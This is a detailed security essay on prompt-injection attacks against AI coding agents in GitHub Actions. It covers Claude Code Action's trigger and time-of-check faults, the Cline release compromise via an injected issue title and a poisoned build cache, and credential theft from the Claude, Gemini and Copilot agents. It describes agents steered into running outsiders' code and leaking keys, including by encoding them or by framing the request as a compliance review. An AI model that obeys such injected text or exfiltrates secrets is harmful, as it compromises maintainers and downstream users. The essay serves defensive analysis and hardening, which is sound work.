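The write-access rule is a poor fit for the popular job of sorting incoming bug reports, because an agent that runs only on reports by the project's own developers is of little use there. Anthropic therefore provides a setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, which lets named users without write access start the agent, or every GitHub user if the project enters an asterisk. Anthropic's workflow for sorting issues allowed everyone, and so did the example file it published for other projects to copy.

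Anthropic's documentation called the setting a significant security risk, suitable only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as those that label issues. RyotaK objects that permission to label issues is broader than it sounds, because the GitHub token permission that lets a workflow add a label also lets it edit or delete other people's issues. The runner also holds the project's Anthropic API key, which is valuable. At the time, Claude posted a summary of its work on a public page, so information could leak even when the agent could do little else.

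RyotaK reported this on 17 January. A month later, attackers exploited a similar configuration at Cline, another coding-agent project. Anthropic released fixes in several rounds between February and April, as RyotaK kept finding ways around them. It turned off the public summary by default, removed secrets from the environment of programs that Claude starts, and restricted the arguments of a command that Claude used to read issues. These changes reduce what a steered agent can leak, but anyone can still start the agent in any project that has left the setting on.

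On 24 February, *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) added a workflow that detects any pull request that introduces or modifies the setting and posts a comment asking for a security review. This catches the mistake early, though a reviewer can ignore the comment. It also does not help projects that had already copied the example, because the copy in their own repository stays the same until they edit it.

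RyotaK advises against using the setting at all, even with few permissions, and mentions having reported around 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Those reports are a strong reason not to rely on the permission system as the only barrier between the public and a runner. But maintainers of busy projects need help with reports from strangers, and they lose that help if they refuse all outsiders. A compromise is to run the sorting job with access to almost nothing worth stealing. The Hacker News recommends giving such a workflow no secrets beyond the API key and the automatic token.

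Open triggers are common with other agents too. Among the 9,265 workflows in *GHAgentCI*, 327 use the GitHub event `pull_request_target`, which can start a workflow with access to the project's secrets when a stranger proposes a change. Only 55% of those restrict who can trigger them, leaving about 147 without a declared restriction. The number of exposed projects may be smaller, because the dataset records only safeguards declared in workflow files, and some of these workflows may rely on a check built into the vendor's action.

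### The issue that changed after approval

The third fault is one of timing, which programmers call *time of check to time of use*. When a maintainer opens an issue that mentions Claude, GitHub creates a *webhook*, a message that records who did what and contains the issue's text at that moment. The action checks the maintainer's permissions against this message. But the runner takes time to start, and the action then fetched the issue again from GitHub. If somebody edited the issue in between, Claude would read text the maintainer never wrote, in a run the maintainer had authorised.

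An outsider cannot normally edit a maintainer's issue. RyotaK got around this by chaining two workflows. An attacker could make the open sorting workflow reveal its token, which could write to issues. The attacker could then wait for a maintainer to mention Claude in an issue and use the token to edit that issue, which reached a second workflow that could change the code. The permission to label issues also allows editing them, so it was unsafe to give to the open workflow. A simpler attack needs no stolen token. If a maintainer mentions Claude below an outsider's comment, the outsider can edit that comment, because GitHub lets people edit their own comments.

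Anthropic closed the gap in several changes. One, recorded in *Claude Code Action*, the project's repository, drops comments that someone edited after the trigger. Another takes the issue's title from the webhook instead of fetching it later, and the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.45* list the same change for the body. The webhook's copy is better where it is available, because Claude receives exactly the text that was there at the time of approval. Dropping an edited comment is also safe, but it loses the whole comment even if the author only corrected a typo. The action needs both methods because a webhook does not contain the whole discussion.

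Anthropic rated the faults that RyotaK reported 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws, and paid $4,800 in rewards. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. The score reflects what an attacker could have done. RyotaK had demonstrated the route through Anthropic's own repository only in test repositories, and The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used it against a live target.

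The same fault exists in workflows with no language model. GitHub Security Lab examined a tool that deploys the code in a pull request after a maintainer approves it in a comment. A contributor could push different code after the approval but before the tool looked up the latest version. The tool's examples now identify the code by a *hash*, a short string that changes whenever the content does. The lab still found a vulnerability when a project allowed deployments from strangers' copies of the code.

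### Version 1.0.185: one event for the permission, another for the content

By August 2026 the action had both a permission check and a filter that excluded late comments. Jha reported in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that version 1.0.185 applied the check and the filter to different events.

The fault affects projects that start Claude by applying a label to an issue. The action correctly identified the person who triggered it from the webhook. It also needed the time of the event to exclude later comments, but it took that time from the most recent use of the same label in the issue's history without checking who had applied it. Someone with the triage role, who can comment and manage labels but cannot start Claude, could therefore remove and reapply the label to move the cutoff later for a run that a maintainer had already authorised.

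In Jha's test, a maintainer applies the label at 10:01 and a triage collaborator comments at 10:02. The maintainer's task for Claude is to copy the latest release approval value from the discussion into a file and push the file to the repository.

| What happens after the comment | Cutoff | Does Claude receive the comment? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10:01 | No | No file |
| The collaborator applies a different label | 10:01 | No | No file |
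| The collaborator reapplies the same label at 10:03 | 10:03 | Yes | Claude writes and pushes the collaborator's value |
| The collaborator reapplies the same label, but the search accepts only the maintainer's events | 10:01 | No | No file |

The collaborator's comment contained a value but no instructions, so training a model to ignore commands in outside text would not have helped. Claude did what the maintainer had asked, using data that should not have been there. Jha ran each case three times, using a local repository and made-up credentials, and got the same results each time.

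The attack needs a label trigger, a collaborator the project has already trusted with the triage role, a short interval before the job reads the history, and a task whose result depends on the late comment. The test task suits the attack unusually well. It has the agent take a release approval from whichever comment came last, and few maintainers would set that up. Anthropic still confirmed the finding and rated it 7.5. Jha had reported it on 5 August, and by 24 August there was no confirmed fixed version.

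Jha suggests several repairs. The simplest is to require that the person in the history match the person in the webhook. This would have stopped the tested attack, but it does not fully identify an event. If the maintainer removed and reapplied the label, the first run could still pick up the second event's time. Jha therefore prefers that the action use a unique event identifier from the original message and refuse to run if more than one event could match.

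### What an approval has to cover

These faults point to a general rule. The software should authorise a person, an event and a particular text together, and then use only what it authorised. Let $u$ be the person, $e$ the event's unique identifier, $C$ the text as it stood at that event, and $H$ a hash function. An approval is then the record

$$A = (u,\; e,\; H(C)).$$

Before the agent reads any text $C'$, ordinary code checks that $u$ has write access, that $u$ caused $e$, and that $H(C') = H(C)$. If any check fails, the run stops and someone has to approve it again.

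The bot fault broke the condition on $u$, because the code treated an account's type as proof of its permissions. The edited issue broke the condition on the text. In version 1.0.185, the action replaced $e$ with a later event that somebody else had caused, so it used the wrong time and therefore the wrong text. The setting that admits everyone deliberately removes the condition on $u$. If the run has powers an attacker would want, checking events and text carefully does not make up for that.

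The rule is harder to apply to a long discussion than to a single file. The action's code runs only after the runner has started, so it cannot record every comment at the moment of approval and has to reconstruct the discussion from timestamps. This is why the choice of event mattered so much. The rule also inconveniences honest users. If a reporter adds a missing error log just after the maintainer mentions Claude, the agent will not receive it, and the maintainer has to ask again.

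### When an authorised person points the agent at a stranger's text

Even when all of this works, Claude can still read a stranger's text during a run that can change the code. Suppose a maintainer with write access reads an outsider's bug report and asks Claude to fix the bug. The account is genuine, nobody has edited the report, and the cutoff comes from the right event, but Claude still reads the outsider's text. The trigger check cannot prevent this without also blocking the job, because projects install the agent partly to deal with strangers' reports.

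A maintainer who mentions Claude is asking it to work on the report, but has not necessarily vouched for every sentence and may not even have seen them all. Issues can contain text that GitHub hides on the page but that a model receives in the raw source, and Microsoft found injection attempts in public repositories that used such text. Anthropic strips out several kinds of hidden text, but warns in its security guide that new techniques may appear and recommends that people review the raw source of outside contributions. Stripping hidden text also does not protect against misleading text that is visible.

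OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the action. When a trusted user asked Claude to look at a stranger's pull request, the action loaded the stranger's version of the project's files, including a settings file that controls which outside tools Claude connects to. The action enabled whatever tools that file listed, so the stranger could run code on the runner without persuading the model of anything. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.74, which restores those settings from the project's own branch before Claude starts, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026). This control is independent of the model, because ordinary code decides which settings to trust. Claude still has to read the pull request, which remains untrusted text.

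Harm can also occur after the agent has finished. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions, separates attacks that act through the agent's tools from attacks in which a later script uses the model's output. In the second kind, an agent with no tools can still cause damage, much as Grok did without a payment tool. The study's detection software uses taint tracking to look for both.

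A project can reduce outside text by listing whose comments Claude may read. This suits discussions among developers, but it can remove details that would have helped Claude fix a bug reported by an outsider. The project can also limit what the run can do. By default, when someone mentions Claude, it puts its changes on a separate branch and supplies a link for a person to open the pull request. That person has a chance to review the code first, but the run's token permits more than these steps, and an attacker who extracts it does not have to follow them.

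Microsoft recommends a stricter limit, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. When a maintainer asks Claude to fix a bug that a stranger reported and push the result, the workflow combines all three. To follow the rule, the project would have to split the work into two jobs. One would read the report and draft a change without any valuable credentials, and the other would publish the change after a person has reviewed it.

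## Cline: from an issue title to a tampered release

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had something close to the split that the Rule of Two calls for. One job on its GitHub repository read strangers' bug reports and had few permissions, while other jobs held the credentials for publishing new versions. In February 2026, someone still published a tampered version of Cline's command-line program. The attack most likely began with the title of a bug report and reached a publishing credential through storage that the jobs shared.

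### December to February

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue to analyse it and give a first response. Its settings let any GitHub user start the agent. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed the weakness within days and reported it privately on 1 January. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists three further attempts to reach the company, including a message to its chief executive, for which he received one ticket number. He published the details on 9 February.

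Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials. The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for Cline's accounts at npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and OpenVSX, a marketplace for code-editor extensions. Khan forwarded the claim, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all the credentials. But according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked.

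On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the attacker had changed a single file so that installing Cline also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the downloads at about 4,000, which is close to normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or an average of about 4,600 every eight hours. The attacker didn't need to lure anyone, because people and build machines were fetching the latest version as usual.

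The advisory rates the severity as low. Likhith is more worried, because OpenClaw can run commands and read credentials, and its background service survives a reboot. Plate points out that the tampered release never started that service, and thinks the attack resembled a prank. Plate's reading fits what happened to users better, but the rating is low because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, when the same change could have installed a program that steals passwords.

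### The links and their controls

| Link in the chain | Ordinary control | Does it depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contained the issue title | Pass only the issue number and let the agent fetch the text | Yes |
| A sorting job could run commands | No shell, and a fixed list of labels | No |
| The sorting job shared a build cache with a release job | Separate caches, or none for releases | No |
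| Credentials for test releases could publish production ones | Separate publisher accounts and package names | No |
| A long-lived token could publish from anywhere | Short-lived credentials only | No |
| Users' machines accepted a release with no record of its origin | Refuse releases that lack an attestation | No |

The first control is the weakest. Cline's workflow pasted each issue's title into the prompt among the maintainers' instructions. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* recommends giving the agent only the issue's number, so that it fetches the text later through a tool call. The model may then be less likely to follow instructions in the text, but it may still follow them. Cline's mistake was common. The study confirmed 496 exploitable workflows among the 13,392 it scanned, and in 429 of them the attack could start from an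 issue's title or body.

### Matching the tools to the task

To sort an issue, an agent has to read it and choose labels. Cline had also given Claude a shell, which can run any command, and tools for editing files and fetching web pages. The company later wrote that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." The shell also made Claude's caution less useful. In Khan's test, Claude only had to agree to install a package, which then ran code that Claude had never read.

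Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. A job that only applies labels can be restricted further. The model returns label names, ordinary code discards any that are not on the project's list, and a separate step applies the rest. An attacker who fully steers the model can then only mislabel an issue. The code has to check the names before any script uses them, because in 419 of the study's 496 cases the attacker's influence passed through the model's output into a later step.

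Software outside the model has to enforce the tool list, and RyotaK's bypasses of Claude Code's permission system suggest that attackers can sometimes get around even an enforced list. The restriction also makes the agent less useful. Without a shell, it cannot run a reporter's example to see whether the bug is real, and maintainers would have to do that themselves.

### Privilege through a shared cache

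Cline had limited the sorting job's GitHub token to reading code and writing to issues. Willison notes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the job had no access to the secrets for publishing releases. Someone reviewing those permissions could have concluded that the worst possible outcomes were vandalised issues and a stolen Anthropic API key.

The list did not include the *build cache*, where GitHub stores downloaded components so that later runs start faster. Any workflow running on the project's main branch could write to this cache, even if it never used caching itself. Cline's nightly workflow, which published a test version, restored components from the same cache and ran with publishing credentials. An attacker who could run commands in the sorting job could therefore leave altered components in the cache, and the nightly job would execute them a few hours later.

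GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, which used to make this attack much harder, but it deletes old entries when the cache is full. It did this once a day until November 2025, and has done it immediately since then. Khan explains that an attacker could now push out the genuine entries and replace them within a single run. GitHub's change, made a month before Cline added its agent, made every job that strangers could influence more dangerous, and it was not visible in Cline's own files.

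A review therefore has to count what other jobs do with anything the job can write. Let $P(j)$ be the permissions that job $j$ holds directly, and write $j \to k$ if $j$ can alter something that job $k$ later executes. The job's effective permissions are then

$$E(j) = P(j) \cup \bigcup_{k \,:\, j \to k} E(k).$$

For Cline's sorting job, $P$ did not include the power to publish, but $E$ did, because a shared cache linked the job to the nightly job. Giving the two jobs separate caches removes that link, whatever the model does.

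Khan advises against using caches in release jobs at all, since the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time. Cline adopted this advice on 9 February. On 26 June GitHub changed the platform so that runs outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but not write to it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). A few projects that filled their cache from such runs must move that step to another workflow. This change reaches far more projects than advice could. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Claude's action in September.

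The cache was dangerous even without an agent. SLSA (2026), which maintains a standard for secure software builds, describes an attack on 11 May on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The attackers submitted a pull request whose code a workflow ran directly, then used the shared cache to reach the release job and publish 84 malicious packages. An agent adds another way for strangers to run code in a low-privilege job. In November, Worty and Madder (2026) disclosed in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that a similar route had led them from OpenAI's issue-labelling workflow to control over the publishing of its Codex agent.

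### Credentials that could publish more than they should

Cline's production release job did not restore anything from the cache, and Cline told Khan that production releases also needed a maintainer's approval. Neither protected production users, because the nightly credentials could also publish production versions. OpenVSX and Microsoft's VS Code marketplace tie a credential to a publisher, and Cline published both versions of its extension under the same publisher. npm can limit a credential to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions. The approval step applied only to the workflow, so anyone with the token could bypass it by publishing directly to the registry, which fell short of what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

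Khan suggests publishing nightly versions from a separate account and under a separate package name. This would keep a tampered nightly build from reaching production users, but testers would still be exposed to it and would have to install a different package.

The stolen npm token also had not expired by the time it was used. Cline had already set up *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts a short-lived credential issued to one workflow. Plate infers from the registry's records that Cline had left the older kind of token enabled as well, although npm recommends restricting such tokens. If Cline had disabled those tokens, the 17 February release would have failed even though staff had deleted the wrong one. Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing.

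That method does not prevent an attack through a poisoned cache. In the TanStack attack, malicious code ran inside the genuine release job and took the short-lived credential while it was valid. An attacker inside Cline's nightly job could have tried the same, but would have had to publish before the credential expired and could not have saved it for a later day.

### What a release attestation can prove

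An *attestation* is a signed record that links a release to the source code and the workflow run that produced it. Earlier versions of Cline's program carried one, but version 2.3.0 did not, and it came from a different publishing account. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, monitors npm for such changes and flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but npm kept serving it for most of the day. Attestations protect users from such a release only if their software refuses to install packages without one.

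Plate thinks developers can check attestations for the packages they install directly, but not for the hundreds or thousands that those packages depend on. Package managers would need an option to block any package that suddenly loses its attestations. This option would have stopped version 2.3.0 without assessing the package's contents. It would also block a legitimate release that a maintainer had to publish by hand during an outage.

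It would not have stopped the TanStack packages, which carried valid attestations because the genuine pipeline had built them. According to SLSA, the attestations correctly identified the repository and workflow, but attackers had tampered with what ran inside the workflow. The stricter level of SLSA's standard requires that one build cannot poison a cache that another uses; without that isolation, a compromised build can still receive a valid attestation.

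### Khan's demonstration and the actual attack

Khan ran the first part of the attack in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key and changing only a small part for logging. Claude executed the outsider's code in every attempt. Khan did not try to poison Cline's real cache or take its credentials. For those steps, he relied on the project's workflow files, the registries' rules and his experience with a cache-poisoning tool he wrote and published.

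Reasoning of that kind can go wrong because small details of the infrastructure decide whether an attack works. Isbarov and colleagues compared live GitHub workflows with three simulators used to test agents. Fourteen attack routes succeeded in the live workflows, but the best simulator missed ten of them and the other two missed all of them. In Cline's case, however, there is evidence from the real system. Several nightly release runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that Khan recognised as typical of his own tool, so someone had apparently poisoned the cache before he published anything.

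After the release, Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found a likely entry point by searching an archive of GitHub activity with Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code. On 28 January, an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened an issue on Cline's repository with an injection in its title and closed it about five minutes later. The title closely followed one that Khan had used in testing. Bargury recovered the title and the altered package it pointed to, but not the script that the package would have downloaded.

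SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) says that the exact method of the token theft has not been publicly confirmed, and no published record connects the account that opened the issue with the person who used the token three weeks later. Bargury's first note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, therefore went a little too far in calling this issue the confirmed entry point. The timing of the injection, the failed nightly runs and the anonymous email does fit together. The email is especially telling because its sender correctly said the npm credential still worked when Cline believed otherwise.

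It is much less clear who did it. Khan owned two of the accounts in the trail but denies owning the one that opened the issue. Bargury believes with high confidence that that account's owner was hunting for bug bounties, because the account had just probed a test repository at the software company New Relic and the payload was harmless. Both facts also fit someone who wanted attention, and a researcher seeking a reward did not need to send software to thousands of strangers.

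### The 39 days before the repair

Khan's public post probably did not lead to the tampered release, although it described the whole method eight days earlier. The suspected attack took place twelve days before the post. Cline also removed the sorting workflow half an hour after it appeared and took the caches out of its publishing jobs the same day, which left anyone who learned the method from the post almost no time to use it.

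His testing is harder to defend. He used a public copy of Cline's repository, and Bargury found that anyone could have read the test titles there from 2 January. A private copy would have kept them hidden. Khan notes that research by the company Aikido Security had already made the general pattern public, so a capable attacker might have found the weakness anyway. But the title used in the attack closely matches the test titles, which suggests that the attacker drew on them.

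Cline had the report for 39 days before it acted, and the suspected attack came on the 27th day. The repair took half an hour and would probably have prevented the theft if Cline had made it before then. Cline told Khan that its response time was "unacceptable". It has since promised a formal process with response deadlines and active monitoring of its security inbox.

After the release, Cline compared the npm packages from the original exposure window file by file with the source code, and traced every extension release to an authorised workflow run. It found no other unauthorised version. In February, staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. Staff must now confirm that the credential itself no longer works, for example by testing that the registry rejects it. Cline has not restored the AI sorting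 workflow, and says that any successor will be limited to read-only operations and will have no shell.

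## Three GitHub agents: secrets leaving through permitted channels

Cline's attacker had to go through a shared cache because the sorting job held no publishing credential. The attack is easier when the credential is already on the agent's machine, because the agent can post it on a public page. In April 2026, Guan (2026) reported stealing credentials this way from three products in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which looks for security flaws in pull requests; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues; and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve issues that a developer assigns to it.

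Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found the weakness in Anthropic's tool and then confirmed it in the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name is a pun on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers use to direct hijacked computers. These attacks needed no such server, because the attacker both gave the instructions and collected the credentials on GitHub.

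### What the agents could reach

An agent on a runner normally needs a key for the language model and a token for GitHub. Workflows often supply them as *environment variables*, named values that the operating system keeps with each running program, or *process*. A process copies these values to every program it starts unless its developers prevent this. Claude Code Security Review did not prevent it, so any command that Claude ran received the project's credentials. The tool also did not limit what Claude could run, and it pasted the pull request's title directly into the prompt.

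| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the outsider controlled | Title of a pull request | Title and comments of an issue | Hidden text in an issue |
| What started the run | The pull request | The issue or comment | A developer assigning the issue |
| Secrets the test exposed | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Gemini API key | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens |
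| Channel | Review comment or workflow log | Issue comment | Commit in a pull request |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Vendor response | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Added instructions to the prompt | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring restrictions |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Google's change and Guan's objection that the Gemini agent kept the same tools. Google's added instructions are not an independent control. Anthropic's block is ordinary code, but its denylist has only one entry, and Guan points out that another command gives the same result.

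Not every project that used these agents was exposed. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* explains that GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows that run on a stranger's pull request. Workflows triggered by the `pull_request_target` event do receive them. According to OODA Loop, most agent integrations need that event, but few of the workflows in GHAgentCI use it, so probably fewer projects were exposed through pull requests than OODA Loop's claim suggests. GitHub doesn't withhold secrets by default from workflows triggered by issues or comments.

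GitHub had given Copilot three defences against credential theft, all outside the model, and all three failed in Guan's test. A filter removed secrets from the shell's environment but left them in two other processes that the shell could inspect. A scanner searched each commit for credentials by looking for the characters that GitHub tokens begin with, so it missed the tokens, which the agent had encoded. A firewall limited which sites the agent could contact but allowed traffic to GitHub, where the agent had to send its work.

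Because these defences were ordinary code, an attacker could not use prompt injection to change their decisions, but could still bypass them through a route they did not cover.

### Why blocking outside traffic did not help

A firewall of this kind allows or blocks traffic based on its destination. Since bug fixes and stolen keys can both be committed to GitHub, the firewall lets both through, and an attacker can read the keys if the repository is public. Blocking GitHub would stop the leak, but it would also stop the agent from delivering any work.

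Firewalls do help against cruder attacks. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes an October test in which the company Adversa AI used a web page to make Copilot CLI, the version that runs on a developer's own computer, send a file of production secrets to an outside server. The file arrived 28 seconds later. An allowlist of destinations would have blocked that server. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. A user who leaves model selection on automatic cannot tell which model is running.

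An allowlist can also include a site that leaks data even if the agent only reads from it. Claude Code's web-fetching tool had pre-approved every page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the site counts requests for certain files as downloads, so an attacker could publish several files, have Claude fetch particular ones, and recover private data from the download counts.

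The same reasoning applies to the very narrow outputs that suit a job like Cline's issue sorting. Suppose that an agent can only choose labels from a list of eight, but can read a key of 100 characters, each one of 64 possible characters. The key contains

$$100 \times \log_2 64 = 600 \text{ bits}.$$

Each run produces one of $2^8 = 256$ sets of labels, so it can convey 8 bits. An attacker who fully steers the agent and can start it at will could extract the key in 75 runs. This would be slow and conspicuous, and limiting runs per user would slow it further. But every set of labels would be valid, so checking the labels would not reveal the leak. Restricting an agent's output gives complete protection only if the agent has no access to secrets.

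### Keeping secrets out of the agent's process

GitHub had already published a design that meets this condition. *Under the hood* (March 2026) describes Agentic Workflows, a separate GitHub product for running agents on GitHub Actions. It warns that a misled agent could encode secrets in issues, pull requests and comments, and aims to give agents no access to secrets.

In this design, the model key is kept in a *proxy*, a small program in its own container. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the model's provider. A second container holds the credentials for other tools. An attacker who steers the agent can still waste the project's money on model requests during the run, but cannot steal the key and use it later.

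A coding agent is hard to isolate completely because it needs compilers, scripts and much of what else is on the runner. As a compromise, GitHub lets the agent see the runner's file system but not change the original files, and hides selected paths. This part of the design resembles a denylist, so the agent could still read a secret stored somewhere that nobody thought to hide.

Isbarov and colleagues found a credential in such a place. GitHub's standard step for downloading a project's code had written the job's token, in encoded form, into the repository's local settings, so removing every secret from the environment variables would have left it there. They discovered this only by trying attacks on real runners, after three simpler attempts had failed against the sandbox and network limits.

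A project can limit the damage from theft of the credentials that an agent must be able to reach. GitHub's automatic token expires when the job finishes, so it may no longer work by the time a thief finds it in a comment. An API key typically works until someone replaces it. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions the job needs, and alerts for traffic spikes or requests from new addresses. Separate keys take more work to manage, but after a leak the project can cancel the exposed key without stopping every other workflow.

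### A separate job that publishes

In Agentic Workflows, the agent can read GitHub but cannot write to it directly. It adds each proposed comment or pull request to a queue. After the agent exits, ordinary code checks the queue against rules the project set in advance, such as allowing only comments, or at most three pull requests per run. The code can also strip web addresses and known secrets before anything becomes public. Because nothing is published until the agent exits, it cannot hold a conversation during the run.

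GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further job that checks the output for injections, leaked secrets and malicious code. GitHub's documentation calls this analysis AI-powered. It may catch things that fixed rules miss, but only the limits on the kind and number of changes are independent controls.

Separating the jobs works only if nothing but the checked output passes between them. OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues ran Codex twice, first to classify an issue and then to act on the result with a GitHub token. Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, found that both runs shared a folder. An attacker could have the first run leave instructions there, and the second run would load them as the project's own. The code between the runs didn't catch this because it checked the classification, which was fine. OpenAI fixed the problem by giving each run its own job and its own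 copy of the code.

The publishing job also cannot detect whether ordinary text is private. In July, Levi's *GitLost* reported that Noma Labs had made an agent in GitHub's new system reveal a private file. The workflow could read all of an organisation's repositories, including private ones, and reply to issues in a public one. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive, and the agent posted the private file as a comment. No credential left the system, and the project had permitted the agent to read the file and post comments.

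Allowing an agent that answers strangers in a public repository to read only that repository would have stopped this without any need to judge the text. The agent would then be unable to answer some legitimate questions, such as those about a public bug caused by private code, and a person would have to answer them. GitHub said in March that it planned controls based on whether a repository is public or private.

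### What a scanner can recognise

Scanning catches accidental leaks better than attacks. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in the local settings files where Claude Code records a user's standing approvals. Developers had published these files with their code. Apiiro found another 1,160 in places such as older versions of files and saved conversations with agents. Nobody had disguised these secrets, so a scanner that looks for standard formats could have caught many of them before publication.

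Leaks in images are harder to catch. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that posted screenshots from more than 300 organisations, some showing billing records. A scanner that searches text for credentials would miss all of them.

A scanner that has the real key can search for that exact value and its common encodings, which is stricter than looking for a familiar prefix. But a steered model can rewrite the key in more ways than any list can cover. Projects should scan, since it takes little effort, but should not rely on scanning to protect a secret the model can read.

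### The file reader outside the sandbox

In June, Microsoft described a fault in Claude Code's GitHub Action that closely resembles the one in Copilot. Anthropic had sandboxed the shell and removed secrets from its environment. But Claude's file-reading tool ran inside Claude Code's own process rather than through the shell. That process still held the Anthropic key, and the tool could open a system file that lists a process's environment variables.

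Anthropic's protection switches on when strangers can start a workflow, and Microsoft tested a workflow of this kind. The injected text presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key before printing it. This avoided a likely refusal by the model and kept GitHub's scanner from detecting the key. Microsoft reported the fault on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the tool's access to a group of sensitive system files.

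Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model run automated tests on the action for an hour without the source code, which produced nothing useful. They then gave the model the code, directed its work, and found the weakness with its help. The action's code is public, so an attacker could do the same.

Anthropic quickly closed the route that Microsoft used, but the fix leaves the key in the process. Any other tool that runs in that process needs the same restriction, and someone has to remember to add it.

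### Novee's three rounds

Meged presented a longer series of faults at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, he tested each vendor's agent on the vendor's own repository with default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration. He found three faults in Claude Code's action, the second and third each after Anthropic had patched the previous one.

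He first got past the filter on shell commands. After Anthropic restricted the shell, he used a command that Claude Code approved automatically as read-only but did not confine to the project's folder. The secrets came out in the run's public summary. Anthropic closed that channel, and he turned to the download counts on Hugging Face. Expert Insights describes the common fault as one component making a decision and another component with more authority relying on it. The command was in fact read-only, for example, but that did not make every file safe to read.

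These rounds show that after one channel is blocked, an attacker can look for another, as long as the agent can read a secret and affect something public. Anthropic's patches left the secret where the agent could reach it, so the rounds do not show whether a design that keeps it elsewhere would also fail. Novee did not repeat Guan's attack, which targeted a different Anthropic tool. Guan told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass after Anthropic's fix, although he expected the method to work with different text.

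The findings also give little evidence of how often attacks succeed in practice, because a skilled researcher needs only one working route. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* says that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Meged's work appeared. Isbarov and colleagues report that the strongest models increasingly resist instructions in ordinary issue or pull-request text, but that every provider they tested was open to at least one serious attack. The most damaging attacks put the instructions in a settings file within the pull request, and the agent loaded that file as if it were the project's own.

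### Bounties without public warnings

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that all three vendors paid Guan, but none published an advisory or assigned a *CVE*, an identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws. Guan said some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* adds that vulnerability scanners cannot flag a flaw that has no CVE.

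Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." After his report, it updated the warning in its documentation, which now says to use the action only on trusted pull requests and recommends that a maintainer approve every run on an outside contribution. This implies that a project that lets strangers start the action has misconfigured it. Requiring approval would probably have stopped Guan's attack, because the malicious title was in plain view. But pull requests from strangers are the ones that most need a security review.

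GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling it a known issue that posed no significant risk and that it could not reproduce. After Guan showed from Copilot's own code that its filter existed to prevent this kind of theft, GitHub reopened the report and called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation". Approval offered little protection in this attack because the developer who assigned the issue to Copilot could not see the hidden text. Google gave no public reason for not issuing an advisory, and none of the companies answered Lyons's questions.

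The Next Web partly defends the vendors, arguing that prompt injection fits the CVE system badly because the weakness lies in how models behave and the available remedies are incomplete. Later cases fit that explanation. The settings-file flaw in Claude Code's action, the Hugging Face channel and a fault in Gemini CLI all received CVEs, and each involved a specific coding error that a new version fixed.

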